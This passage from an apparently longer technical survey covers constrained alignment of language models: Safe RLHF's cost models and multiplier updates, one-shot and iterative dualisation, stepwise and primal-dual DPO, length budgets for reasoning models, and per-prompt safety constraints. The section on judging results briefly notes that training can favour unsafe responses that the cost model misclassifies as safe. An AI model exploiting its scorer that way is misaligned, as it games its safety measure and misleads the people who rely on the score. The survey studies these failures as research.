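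Dai and colleagues use labels to set the zero point of the cost scale. Crowdworkers mark each response as safe or harmful, where "safe" means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then rank the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model, whose loss pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. σ(c) is the cost model's estimate of the probability that a response with cost c is harmful, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at a cost of −3.

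Asking two separate questions also made the rankings more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Training reduced harm much less when the researchers used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, instead of a cost model that combined rankings with labels.

### How Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier

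Dai and colleagues start by requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limit the average cost instead, E c ≤ d. They ran three rounds of training, with d set to 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. An average cost of −3 doesn't determine how often responses are harmful, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Case 5 covers this problem.

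Training alternates between PPO updates of the policy and updates of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(E c − d)

Here α is a step size and E c is a moving average of recent costs. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but small multipliers change slowly because each update changes λ by about α·λ²·(E c − d). With α = 0.01 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 0.02, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0002. If λ has become small during a safe period, it will take many updates to respond to a new violation.

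The policy update divides the combined signal r − λ·c by 1 + λ. The reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), so the two weights add up to one. These are the softmax weights of Case 2 for a single constraint, with z_0 = 0 and z_1 = ln λ.

The KL penalty stays outside this division, with a constant weight of β/2. Its strength relative to the reward is therefore β·(1 + λ)/2, which doubles when λ rises from 1 to 3. So a higher multiplier also keeps the model closer to its reference, unlike in the standard Lagrangian with a fixed β.

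*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to multimodal models.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. In each round, they collected new preference data, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy, using the previous round's model as the reference. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these prompts to the training set.

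Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. When people compared the models, the Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

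The fall in harmful responses came partly from the attack prompts and new preference data, so a comparison within the first round isolates the multiplier's effect better. The researchers trained models with seven fixed penalty weights on the cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed safety for helpfulness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below the one trained with an adjustable multiplier.

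This last result is surprising because, with a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should lead to the same policy. However, the theory assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight. A changing multiplier may have helped because PPO stops well short of that optimum, or the best fixed weight may lie between the values tested. A run with the final multiplier as a fixed weight would have helped distinguish these explanations.

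### Computing the multiplier before training

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) compute the multiplier first and then train the policy once. This avoids the instability of joint updates and the need to retrain for every new multiplier.

They state the requirement as an improvement over the reference model. If s is a safety score, such as the negative of the cost, the average of s must rise by at least b, so the margin is h = s − E_ref s − b, where E_ref s is the reference model's average. (The section on targets compares relative and absolute thresholds.)

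The developer can find λ using only reweighted samples from the reference model, as in the first stage of GDC in Case 1. Here each response has weight exp((r + λ·h)/β), which also depends on its reward r. The developer takes the weighted average of h for each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. They lower λ while this overall average is positive, raise it while the average is negative, and stop when either the average or λ reaches zero. They then train the policy once, with r + λ·h as the reward.

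For example, suppose there is one prompt with four sampled responses, β = 1, and a required safety improvement of 0.5. The average safety score of the four responses is zero.

| Response | Reward | Safety | Share at λ = 0 | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 64% | 13% | 6% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 24% | 37% | 32% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9% | 37% | 45% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3% | 13% | 17% |
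| Average safety | | | −1.17 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Maximising the reward alone would make the model less safe than the reference model. A multiplier of 1.34 raises the average safety score to the required minimum. Huang and colleagues illustrate the search for the multiplier with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. The developer can reuse the same samples for other values of b or β. Huang and colleagues also offer a version that trains on human preference pairs without separate reward and safety models.

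The calculation predicts the average safety of the ideal tilted policy, but nothing in the procedure checks the network that training actually produces.

### Measuring the trained model

Zhang and colleagues add that check with an iterative method, which starts from the one-shot multiplier and trains for one epoch. It then samples responses from the trained model, measures their average safety and updates λ by dual descent before the next epoch. Both methods train the policy with DPO for four epochs, so the iterative version adds only the time needed to sample and score responses. Sampling and scoring 64 responses to each of 600 prompts took about 50 minutes per update. A full run took about six hours on a handful of workstation GPUs, compared with about three and a half for the one-shot method.

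The experiment again used Alpaca-7B, with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of helpfulness and safety preferences. The reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF scored the outputs. The table shows the improvement over Alpaca-7B on test prompts at each of seven required safety gains.

| Required safety gain | Safety, one-shot | Safety, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative |
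|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The one-shot method fell short at every requirement from 3 to 7 and overshot at 8 and 9. The iterative method met every requirement except 4, and its safety score differed from the requirement by 0.74 points on average, compared with 1.52 for the one-shot method. At a requirement of 9, however, the iterative method overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot method by only 0.6. Overshooting still meets the minimum but may sacrifice helpfulness unnecessarily.

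The iterative results for requirements of 3 and 4 match in every published digit, including the confidence intervals. They may come from a single trained model, in which case the table contains six independent iterative results rather than seven. The confidence intervals, roughly ±0.7 points for most of the iterative safety scores, cover variation among test responses but not variation between training runs.

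The difference between the ideal policy and the trained network is a likelier cause of the one-shot method's errors than sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues found that 600 prompts with 64 responses were enough for the multiplier to settle, so sampling noise is probably not the main cause. Training used β = 0.1, and the scores ranged over tens of points. If one response's combined score is one point higher than another's, the ideal policy raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The ideal policy would therefore almost always give one of the highest-scoring responses, which is hard to train a network to do in four epochs of DPO.

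The iterative models were also more helpful at every requirement, and safer at all but one. A better multiplier alone doesn't explain this, because changing λ should trade one score against the other. Some of the advantage may therefore come from other differences between the two sets of runs, such as the batch size and a setting for the reference model. The theory doesn't predict an advantage either, since Zhang and colleagues prove a tighter error bound for the one-shot policy than for the iterative one when the multipliers are similar in size.

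### Two requirements at once

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues maximised helpfulness while requiring improvements in both harmlessness and humour. They trained a LLaMA2-7B model for three iterations under each of 14 combinations of targets and tested it on 2,000 prompts. Half of the combinations appear below.

| Harmlessness target | Achieved | Humour target | Achieved | Helpfulness gain |
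|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.04 | +1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.94 | +0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.58 | +0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.21 | −0.02 |

Across all 14 combinations, the helpfulness gain ranged from +1.11 to −0.02 and generally shrank as the targets rose. At the strictest combination, the two requirements eliminated the gain. The largest gain slightly overstates what is achievable while meeting the targets, because that model missed both of them.

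Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfied the constraints. Seven of the 14 met both targets. Four more fell short by so little that sampling error could explain it, and the other three, in the first three rows of the table, clearly missed at least one target. Infeasible targets probably don't explain these misses. The model in the third row reached only 0.94 on humour against a target of 1.20, but the model in the last row reached 1.21 while also being much more harmless. Three iterations may have been too few for the two multipliers to settle.

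### Other ways to solve the problem

The experiments described so far in this section used separate reward and safety models. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) shows how to apply the two requirements one after the other, using preference data directly. The exponential tilt splits into two factors:

exp((r + λ·s)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(s/(β/λ))

A developer can therefore train a model for helpfulness with KL weight β, then train the result for safety with KL weight β/λ, using the helpful model as the new reference. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the second weight is 0.05. In theory, the order of the two steps doesn't matter. The drawback is that the developer has to supply λ.

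Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, find λ as part of training. They first train a helpful model π_r with DPO. For a given λ, the tilt formula then expresses the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt through the policies alone:

c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) = (β/λ)·[log(π_r(y₁ | x)/π(y₁ | x)) − log(π_r(y₂ | x)/π(y₂ | x))]

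The policy π can therefore learn directly from pairs that people have ranked for harm, with no separate cost model. This training step is the same as the second stage of stepwise alignment with DPO, because the original reference model cancels out. The new element is a loop around this step that estimates the average cost after each round and updates λ. Du and colleagues report that the method performs better than plain stepwise alignment and comparably to a practical variant with no theoretical guarantee.

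Lagrange Large Language Models (L3Ms), which Guneet Dhillon and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, minimise an ordinary fine-tuning loss while requiring minimum average scores. They enforce each minimum with a logarithmic barrier, the penalty −μ·log(E h), where E h is the average margin above the minimum. The gradient of this penalty gives the constraint an effective multiplier of μ/E h, so L3Ms need no separate multiplier update. With μ = 0.1, the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 10 as the average margin shrinks from 1 to 0.01. Lowering μ during training lets the model move closer to the minimum. The logarithm is undefined when the average margin is negative, so a model that starts in violation needs a modified barrier.

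Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. They find λ by binary search on sampled responses, then generate N responses to each user's prompt and return the one with the highest r − λ·c. Changing the safety limit requires only a new search for λ, but generating each answer takes N times as much computation.

| Method | What the developer trains | How the multiplier is set | Guarantee |
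|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updates during PPO | None for the final policy |
| One-shot | Reward model, safety model, policy (once) | Calculation from reference samples | Near-optimal if the network can closely represent the ideal policy |
| Iterative | Reward model, safety model, policy (several rounds) | Measurement of the trained policy | As for one-shot, with a different error bound |
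| Stepwise | Helpful model, then final policy | Developer's choice | Error grows with the distance from the correct multiplier |
| Primal-dual DPO | Helpful model, then final policy (several rounds) | Updates between rounds | Bounds on lost reward and on constraint violation |
| L3M | Policy, with reward models for the required scores | Implicit in the barrier | For convex problems, within μ of the optimum per constraint |
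| Inference-time search | Reward model and cost model | Binary search on sampled responses | Average cost of the ideal tilted policy |

The first three methods and the last need less training when reward and safety models are already available. Du and colleagues describe training two models instead of three as their main practical advantage. They caution that the theoretical results for these methods rest on different assumptions, so they can't be compared directly.

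Chittepu and colleagues say that the guarantee in the last row applies when the system chooses among complete responses, but it is weaker in practice because picking the best of N responses only approximates the tilted policy. With N = 1, for instance, the user gets the reference model's answer whatever the value of λ. In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the calculated multiplier was close to the value at which average cost meets the limit, which suggests that the approximation was good enough there.

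### Who judges the result

Several of these experiments used the same scores to guide training and to measure its success. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained and tested with the same reward and cost models. Their main results therefore show that the method can move an average score to a target, but not that the score still reflects harm after training has optimised against it. The cost models in the Safe RLHF experiments already misclassified between 4% and 15% of labelled test responses, and training can make such errors more common by favouring unsafe responses that the cost model classifies as safe.

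Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the one-shot and iterative models. It tended to rate the iterative model higher on both helpfulness and safety at most requirement levels. On 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of adversarial requests, the iterative model did better on safety at every level. These results support the ranking of the two methods but can't confirm that either met its target, because the targets are in the units of the original safety score.

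The average safety score is a poor guide to any single response. At a requirement of 7, the one-shot model's average safety score had risen by 6.5 points, but the model still listed nine money-laundering methods when asked for them. The iterative model declined the request, but added the confused claim that money launderers would use legal processes.

Chittepu and colleagues found a clearer disagreement between judges. They trained their own reward and cost models and tested with different ones, published by the group behind Safe RLHF. As scored by the published models, the selected answers became less harmful and less helpful as λ increased, as intended. GPT-4o-mini's judgements barely differed between no safety penalty, the calculated multiplier (0.6 for Llama) and a much larger one (2.0).

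Their explanation is that GPT-4o-mini largely merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. They therefore recommend the specialised models for judging the trade-off. But the results are also consistent with λ selecting for features that those models reward and other readers barely notice. Human ratings of the same answers could help decide between the two explanations.

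Safe RLHF had the best overall trade-off for Llama by both kinds of judge. Choosing the best of N responses came close to SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that reverses a preference pair when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. Methods that used λ to steer each token did worse on helpfulness as scored by the specialised models, and their average scores were below the unmodified model's.

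The crowdworkers' judgement of the Safe RLHF models is still the strongest evidence that a constraint of this kind can accompany a real fall in harm. But the crowdworkers applied the same 14 categories that defined harm in the training data, so they may not have counted harms outside those categories.

### Use by AI laboratories

These experiments come mainly from university researchers and use open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They don't establish whether frontier laboratories train their own models under constraints. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of the alternative, in which developers use different models for different properties and adjust the weights between them by hand.

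A laboratory's use of separate reward models for helpfulness and safety would not show which approach it takes, because both approaches use them. A published limit on an average score, together with a multiplier that training adjusts to meet it, would be better evidence. Zhang and colleagues say that their method still needs testing on large models and under more complex constraints.

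## Case 4: holding average response length to a budget

The safety scores in Case 3 might not have measured harm accurately, so a model could reach its target without becoming safer. Length does not have this problem because software can count tokens exactly. If a model trained to a length budget still exceeds it, the cause is either the optimisation or a difference between training and use.

Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write unnecessarily long chains of thought, which cost time and computing power. *LACONIC* treats the reduction of length as a constrained problem:

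maximise E r subject to E L ≤ B

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the response, and B is the budget. The policy trains with GRPO, and the multiplier follows the usual update, with the excess measured as a fraction of the budget:

λ ← λ + η·(L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and Λ

Here L̄ is the average length in the current batch, and Λ is a ceiling on the multiplier.

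### Linear and clipped costs

The standard Lagrangian scores each response as r − λ·(L − B)/B. The penalty is linear in length, so each additional token lowers the score by the same amount, even in a response well under the budget. With B = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, cutting a correct answer from 300 tokens to 200 raises its score by 0.01, as much as cutting it from 3,000 to 2,900.

In theory this does no harm, because λ falls once the average is below B, but the policy can change much faster than λ. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, with a linear cost and a budget of 550 tokens, the average response shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. Even at that length, each update lowers λ by only about 0.98η. With η = 0.002, a step size from their other experiments, λ would take about 150 updates to fall from 0.3 to zero,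 and training would favour shorter responses throughout.

*LACONIC* therefore trains the policy on a clipped cost:

c = max((L − B)/B, 0)

Under a budget of 1,000 tokens, responses of 200 and 900 tokens now both receive no penalty, and one of 1,500 tokens receives a penalty of 0.5. With this change, training no longer collapsed.

The effect on the finished models is less consistent. The Qwen model recovered from its collapse, and the two costs ended almost level, at 37.2% accuracy with 576 tokens for the linear cost and 566 for the clipped one. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model already trained on mathematics, the linear cost also caused an early collapse, but the final responses were longer than with the clipped cost (3,281 tokens against 2,119, for a budget of 1,500). Ordinary GRPO with no length cost gave 3,484 tokens. Perhaps the collapse drove λ to zero, leaving little pressure on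 length.

### The policy and the multiplier follow different costs

The multiplier λ is still updated from the plain average length. If it were updated from the clipped cost, which is never negative, λ would rise whenever a single response exceeded the budget and would never fall. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, also uses the plain average length to update the multiplier in a Lagrangian method it includes for comparison. The paper's length reward is flat below the target, so it would give the multiplier no signal once the model was inside the budget.

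This mismatch creates a separate problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, half are hard, and the average budget is 2,000 tokens per response. The model can solve an easy problem in either 400 or 1,600 tokens. On a hard problem, it can use 3,600 tokens and solve it, or use 1,600 and give a wrong answer. The best policy uses 400 tokens on easy problems and 3,600 on hard ones, which solves them all and averages 2,000 tokens.

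Training with a small linear penalty finds this policy, because the 400-token solution then scores higher than the 1,600-token one. Under the clipped penalty the two score the same, so training doesn't push a model that starts with 1,600-token solutions to shorten them. Its average is then 2,600 tokens and λ rises, but the higher λ only puts pressure on the answers to hard problems. The clipped penalty thus weakens the main argument for a budget on the average, which is that savings on easy prompts can offset longer answers to hard ones.

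### A ceiling on the multiplier

If λ rises far enough, a short wrong answer scores better than a long correct one. A correct answer longer than B scores 1 − λ·(L − B)/B, and a wrong answer inside the budget scores 0, so the correct one stays ahead as long as λ < B/(L − B). The longest possible response gives the strictest condition. If training stops every response at L_max tokens, the ceiling is

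Λ = B/(L_max − B)

With B = 2,000 and L_max = 4,000, the ceiling on λ is 1. In the example above, solving a hard problem then scores at least 0.2, so the model keeps solving hard problems. But λ stays at its ceiling, and the average response length stays at 2,600 tokens, 600 over budget.

The convergence proof in *LACONIC* excludes this case by assuming that some λ no higher than Λ can meet the budget. It also assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current λ and that average length changes smoothly with λ. The final policy's expected reward is then at most λ·C* below that of the best policy within the budget, where λ is the final multiplier and C* is that best policy's average clipped cost.

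Since the best policy averages at most B tokens and never exceeds L_max, C* is at most (L_max − B)/L_max. With λ at its ceiling, the bound becomes B/L_max. For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000, this is 0.5, so the guarantee would still hold if a model that could have solved 80% of problems solved only 30%. The bound is more useful when computed with the actual multiplier. If λ settles at 0.1, the loss is at most 0.05.

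### Results on mathematics problems

The researchers trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, cutting off every response at about 4,000 tokens. They tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table gives pass@1 (the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt) and response length, both averaged over the four benchmarks.

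| Model | Budget | Before | GRPO without a budget | GRPO with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 | 51.06%, 5,176 tokens | 48.40%, 3,484 tokens | 50.28%, 2,462 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,500 | 46.71%, 9,940 tokens | 44.53%, 4,892 tokens | 44.63%, 2,914 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | not reported | 55.00%, 2,042 tokens | 52.23%, 1,096 tokens |

DeepScaleR's responses became 52% shorter, while its average accuracy fell by less than a point. Accuracy changed more on some benchmarks, falling by 4.0 points on AIME and 3.0 on OlympiadBench and rising by 4.1 on Minerva. The losses are on benchmarks where long reasoning is most likely to help, though the AIME figure is imprecise because the benchmark has only 30 problems.

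Much of the shortening would have happened without a budget. GRPO alone produced 62% of the reduction for DeepScaleR and 72% for the DeepSeek model, probably because a response that reaches the 4,000-token limit before giving its answer receives no reward. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same DeepSeek model with a token limit but no length penalty, and tested it on a partly different set of benchmarks. A limit of 8,192 tokens cut the average response from 10,177 tokens to 2,915 and accuracy from 56.9% to 55.3%. With a limit of 4,096, accuracy fell to 49.4% overall and from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME.

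Compared with GRPO alone, the budget shortened DeepScaleR's responses by 29% and the DeepSeek model's by 40%, with no loss of accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, it shortened responses by 46%, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points. An earlier method, *Leash* (2025), also combines a one-sided penalty with an adaptive multiplier, and reports using about 60% fewer tokens without losing accuracy on models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters.

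### Why the models exceed their budgets in testing

During training, *LACONIC* kept the average length close to the budget. In testing, every model exceeded it. The excess grew in relative terms as the researchers tightened DeepScaleR's budget:

| Budget in training | Average length in testing | Excess | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.28% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.11% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.33% |
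| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.05% |

One reason is that the prompts were different. With the 2,000-token budget, the model averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 1,869 on Minerva, but 2,448 on OlympiadBench and 3,976 on AIME. The reported average gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as the much larger MATH set.

The other reason is that the length limit changed between training and testing. The token count was exact in both, but responses in training were cut off at about 4,000 tokens, so the constrained feature was the smaller of L and 4,000. In testing, a response that would have been cut off there can continue to 32,000 tokens. Fewer than 2% of responses doing so would be enough to explain the whole excess of 462 tokens at the 2,000-token budget.

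A developer who wants an average of 2,000 tokens in use may therefore need a lower budget in training, or a training limit as high as the one in use. *When Rewards Disagree* adjusted its training target by trial, settling on 2,500 tokens, which brought the finished model's response length within a few percent of another method's.

### Does the multiplier need to change during training?

The method is not sensitive to how fast the multiplier moves. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3% and length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens when η varied tenfold. Halving the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.15 made almost no difference. Both values are well below the 0.6 that the formula gives for this budget, so even a correct answer of 4,000 tokens kept at least half its reward.

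Replacing the adaptive multiplier with a constant mattered much more. These runs used DeepScaleR and a budget of 1,000:

| Multiplier | Pass@1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

The adaptive run produced responses about as short as the run with λ = 0.05 and was 5.5 points more accurate. A well-chosen constant weight would not explain this difference, since a constant between 0.01 and 0.05 would presumably give results between those in the two rows. The adaptive run may have done better because its multiplier can fall to zero when a batch is within the budget, so the next update trains only for correctness.

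*LACONIC* tests only three fixed weights and reports one result for each, which is thin evidence for its conclusion that adaptation is essential. Its method also adds the cost to the reward before GRPO standardises the sum. This order distorted the weights in Case 2, so a fixed weight might do better if the two signals were standardised separately.

### Length targets in the prompt

A fixed weight can control length well if the penalty itself contains the target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each prompt and use the reward

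r − α·|n − L|

where n is the requested length and α = 0.0003. A response that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. Whatever the value of α, the penalty is smallest at L = n, so α determines how firmly the model keeps to the target and not where the target lies. On mathematics benchmarks, the average length came within about 3% of the request. On other subjects the error was 20–40%. These figures compare averages, so responses that are too long and too short can cancel out.

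The drawback of this precision is that the model uses nearly as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones. *LACONIC* reports that L1's exact version averaged 3,734 tokens on MATH and 4,138 on the harder AIME. The LACONIC model averaged 1,556 and 3,976, so it adapted far more to difficulty despite the clipped cost.

Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats n as a maximum. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by α·(n − L) + 0.5, clipped to between 0 and 1. A correct answer at the limit scores 0.5, and one slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong answer, which serves the same purpose as the ceiling on λ. In the same comparison, this version averaged 45.4% with 2,231 tokens, while DeepScaleR trained to a budget of 1,500 averaged 48.3% with 2,119.

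Fixed weights can also be too weak for the training time available. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) applied L1's exact penalty, with the same α, to a 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty had worked in tests on smaller models, but in the large runs length errors fell so slowly that training ended before the model could follow a thinking budget precisely, even though the rewards for solving problems rose significantly. An adaptive multiplier would have kept increasing the penalty's weight, perhaps at the expense of correct answers.

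In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compare fixed and learned penalties for agents that see their remaining budget at every turn. They measure how often an agent finishes its task within the budget, and how far each method falls short of the best one at that budget. A fixed penalty with the same shape as the clipped cost did worst, with an average shortfall of 14.0 percentage points. A learned penalty for going over budget, combined with a penalty for the amount over, did best, at 2.9 points. Giving no reward to runs that went over budget came close, at 3.3 points.

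The clipped penalty may do badly here because a run just over budget loses almost no reward in training but counts as a failure in the evaluation. This mismatch matters less when the limit applies to an average. A linear penalty starting from the first action had an average shortfall of only 3.7 points, so linear penalties do not always cause the collapse seen in *LACONIC*.

### When quality has no right answer

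The formula for Λ relies on the gap of 1 between correct and wrong answers. Scores from a reward model that grades essays or advice have no such gap, so even a small length bonus can reverse the judgement of a response. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the response's own reward does not change.

Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.48. The second is above the mean of 0.54, so GRPO makes it more likely. If the last two are short and each receive a bonus of 0.10, the mean rises to 0.59 and GRPO makes the second response less likely. With pass-or-fail rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same bonuses would raise the mean only from 0.50 to 0.55, and the second response would stay well above it. When the researchers applied an existing length reward to stored responses, it reversed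 the sign of 11.7% of the advantages under graded scores and 0.3% when they converted the scores to pass or fail.

The method calculates each response's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage response. The bonus is larger when the positive-advantage responses are close in quality, and it never changes an advantage's sign.

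On Qwen3-4B, this reduced average length to 2,845 tokens, from 4,207 when training on quality alone, while the average benchmark score went from 32.0 to 32.3. Two earlier length rewards scored about 29 at similar lengths. Preventing reversals explains only part of the advantage. When Weng and colleagues set the reversed advantages to zero in one of those earlier methods, it kept 86.8% of the quality gain, up from 75.5%, while their own method kept 102.0%.

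This method uses a fixed bonus size rather than a token budget, and the researchers trained with several values to see what length each produced. A multiplier could adjust the bonus until the average length met a budget, but if the largest safe bonus were not enough, the developer would again have to choose between the budget and quality.

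## Case 5: requirements that must hold for every prompt

In Case 4, an average budget was useful because short answers to easy problems left room for long answers to hard ones. Averaging is much harder to defend when the feature measures harm, because safe answers to other people do not help a person who receives dangerous advice.

Suppose a cost model scores a language model's responses to 100 prompts, and a cost above 0 means that a response is harmful. The costs are −1 on 95 prompts and +15 on the other five. The average is (75 − 95)/100 = −0.2, so the model meets a limit of 0 on the average cost despite five seriously harmful responses. Making the safe responses safer would allow more failures. If each safe response scores −1, the limit allows up to six responses in 100 to score +15, but if each scores −10, it allows up to 40.

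Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. They trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the average limit made it no safer, presumably because the model already met the constraint, so the constraint did not affect the policy.

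With an indicator feature, a safe response scores 0, so it can't offset a harmful one. But failures can still be concentrated in a small share of prompts. If 5% of prompts ask about medicines, and the model gives dangerous answers to 20% of those and to no others, its overall failure rate is only 1%.

Training with a single multiplier tends to produce this pattern. If failing and succeeding earn the same reward, the exponential tilt changes the odds of failure by the same factor on every prompt. Suppose the reference model fails 90% of the time on 5% of prompts and 1% of the time on the rest. Dividing the odds of failure by about 37 lowers the overall failure rate to 1%, but the model still fails 19.5% of the time on the difficult prompts and 0.03% of the time on the others.

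### What an average guarantees

For an indicator, a limit on the average is exactly a limit on the rate. For a graded cost that is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often the cost can be large. If E c ≤ d, then for any t > 0

P(c ≥ t) ≤ d/t

Responses with a cost of at least t contribute at least t·P(c ≥ t) to the average cost, and no other response can lower it. If the average cost is 0.1, for example, at most 1% of responses can have a cost of 10 or more.

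The cost models in Case 3 give negative scores to safe responses, so the inequality doesn't apply to them directly. If costs never fall below −m, the inequality applies to c + m and gives P(c ≥ t) ≤ (d + m)/(t + m). For d = 0 and t = 15, the bound is 6.25% when m = 1 and 40% when m = 10, in line with the six and 40 failures above. If a learned cost has no lower bound, there is no such guarantee.

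Markov's inequality also applies to the failure rate on each prompt. If the overall failure rate is 1%, at most 5% of prompts can have a failure rate of 20% or more. The medicines example is therefore the worst case that a 1% limit allows at that failure rate.

### One multiplier per training example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the single average with a separate constraint for each training example:

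minimise the average of ℓ₀ subject to ℓ_i ≤ ε for every example i

Here ℓ₀ is the loss on the main task, and ℓ_i measures how poorly the model meets the requirement on example i. For a harmful request, ℓ_i could be the negative log-probability of a standard refusal. The model computes this probability directly, so training needs no sampled responses. The constraint applies to the probability of that fixed text, not to what the model writes.

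Each example has its own multiplier λ_i. An average constraint amounts to forcing all of them to be equal. Because networks make the problem non-convex, the researchers add a quadratic term, which gives an augmented Lagrangian. With v_i = ℓ_i − ε as the violation and a constant α > 0, training minimises the average of

ℓ₀ + α·max(0, v_i + λ_i/(2α))² − λ_i²/(4α)

The derivative with respect to v_i gives the requirement on example i a weight of max(0, λ_i + 2α·v_i). The multiplier λ_i accumulates past violations, while 2α·v_i changes immediately with the current one. Once an example meets its limit by a wide enough margin, its weight is zero, so widening the margin further does not reduce the penalty.

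The multiplier then changes by η·max(v_i, −λ_i/(2α)), where η is the step size. Each multiplier changes only when its example appears in a batch, so it changes about ten times in a run of ten passes through the data. The method stores one extra number per example, and in the retrieval experiment it took no longer per pass than the alternatives.

The constraint may be impossible to satisfy on some examples, for instance because their labels are wrong. The relaxed version gives each example a slack u_i ≥ 0 and loosens the constraint to ℓ_i ≤ ε + u_i. It also adds κ·u_i² to the loss, a penalty that rises slowly at first and faster as the slack grows. At the optimum, u_i = λ_i/(2κ), so the examples whose constraints are hardest to enforce get the most slack. With κ = 10, an effective multiplier of 4 gives a slack of 0.2, and a multiplier of 0.4 gives 0.02.

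### Refusals, tool calls and retrieval

In the first experiment, the aim was to keep a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to harmless instructions close to its original answers. The probability of a standard refusal had to be above a threshold for each of about 12,000 harmful prompts and below a threshold for each harmless prompt. The harmful prompts covered violence, financial crime and privacy violations, and the researchers kept only those on which all annotators agreed.

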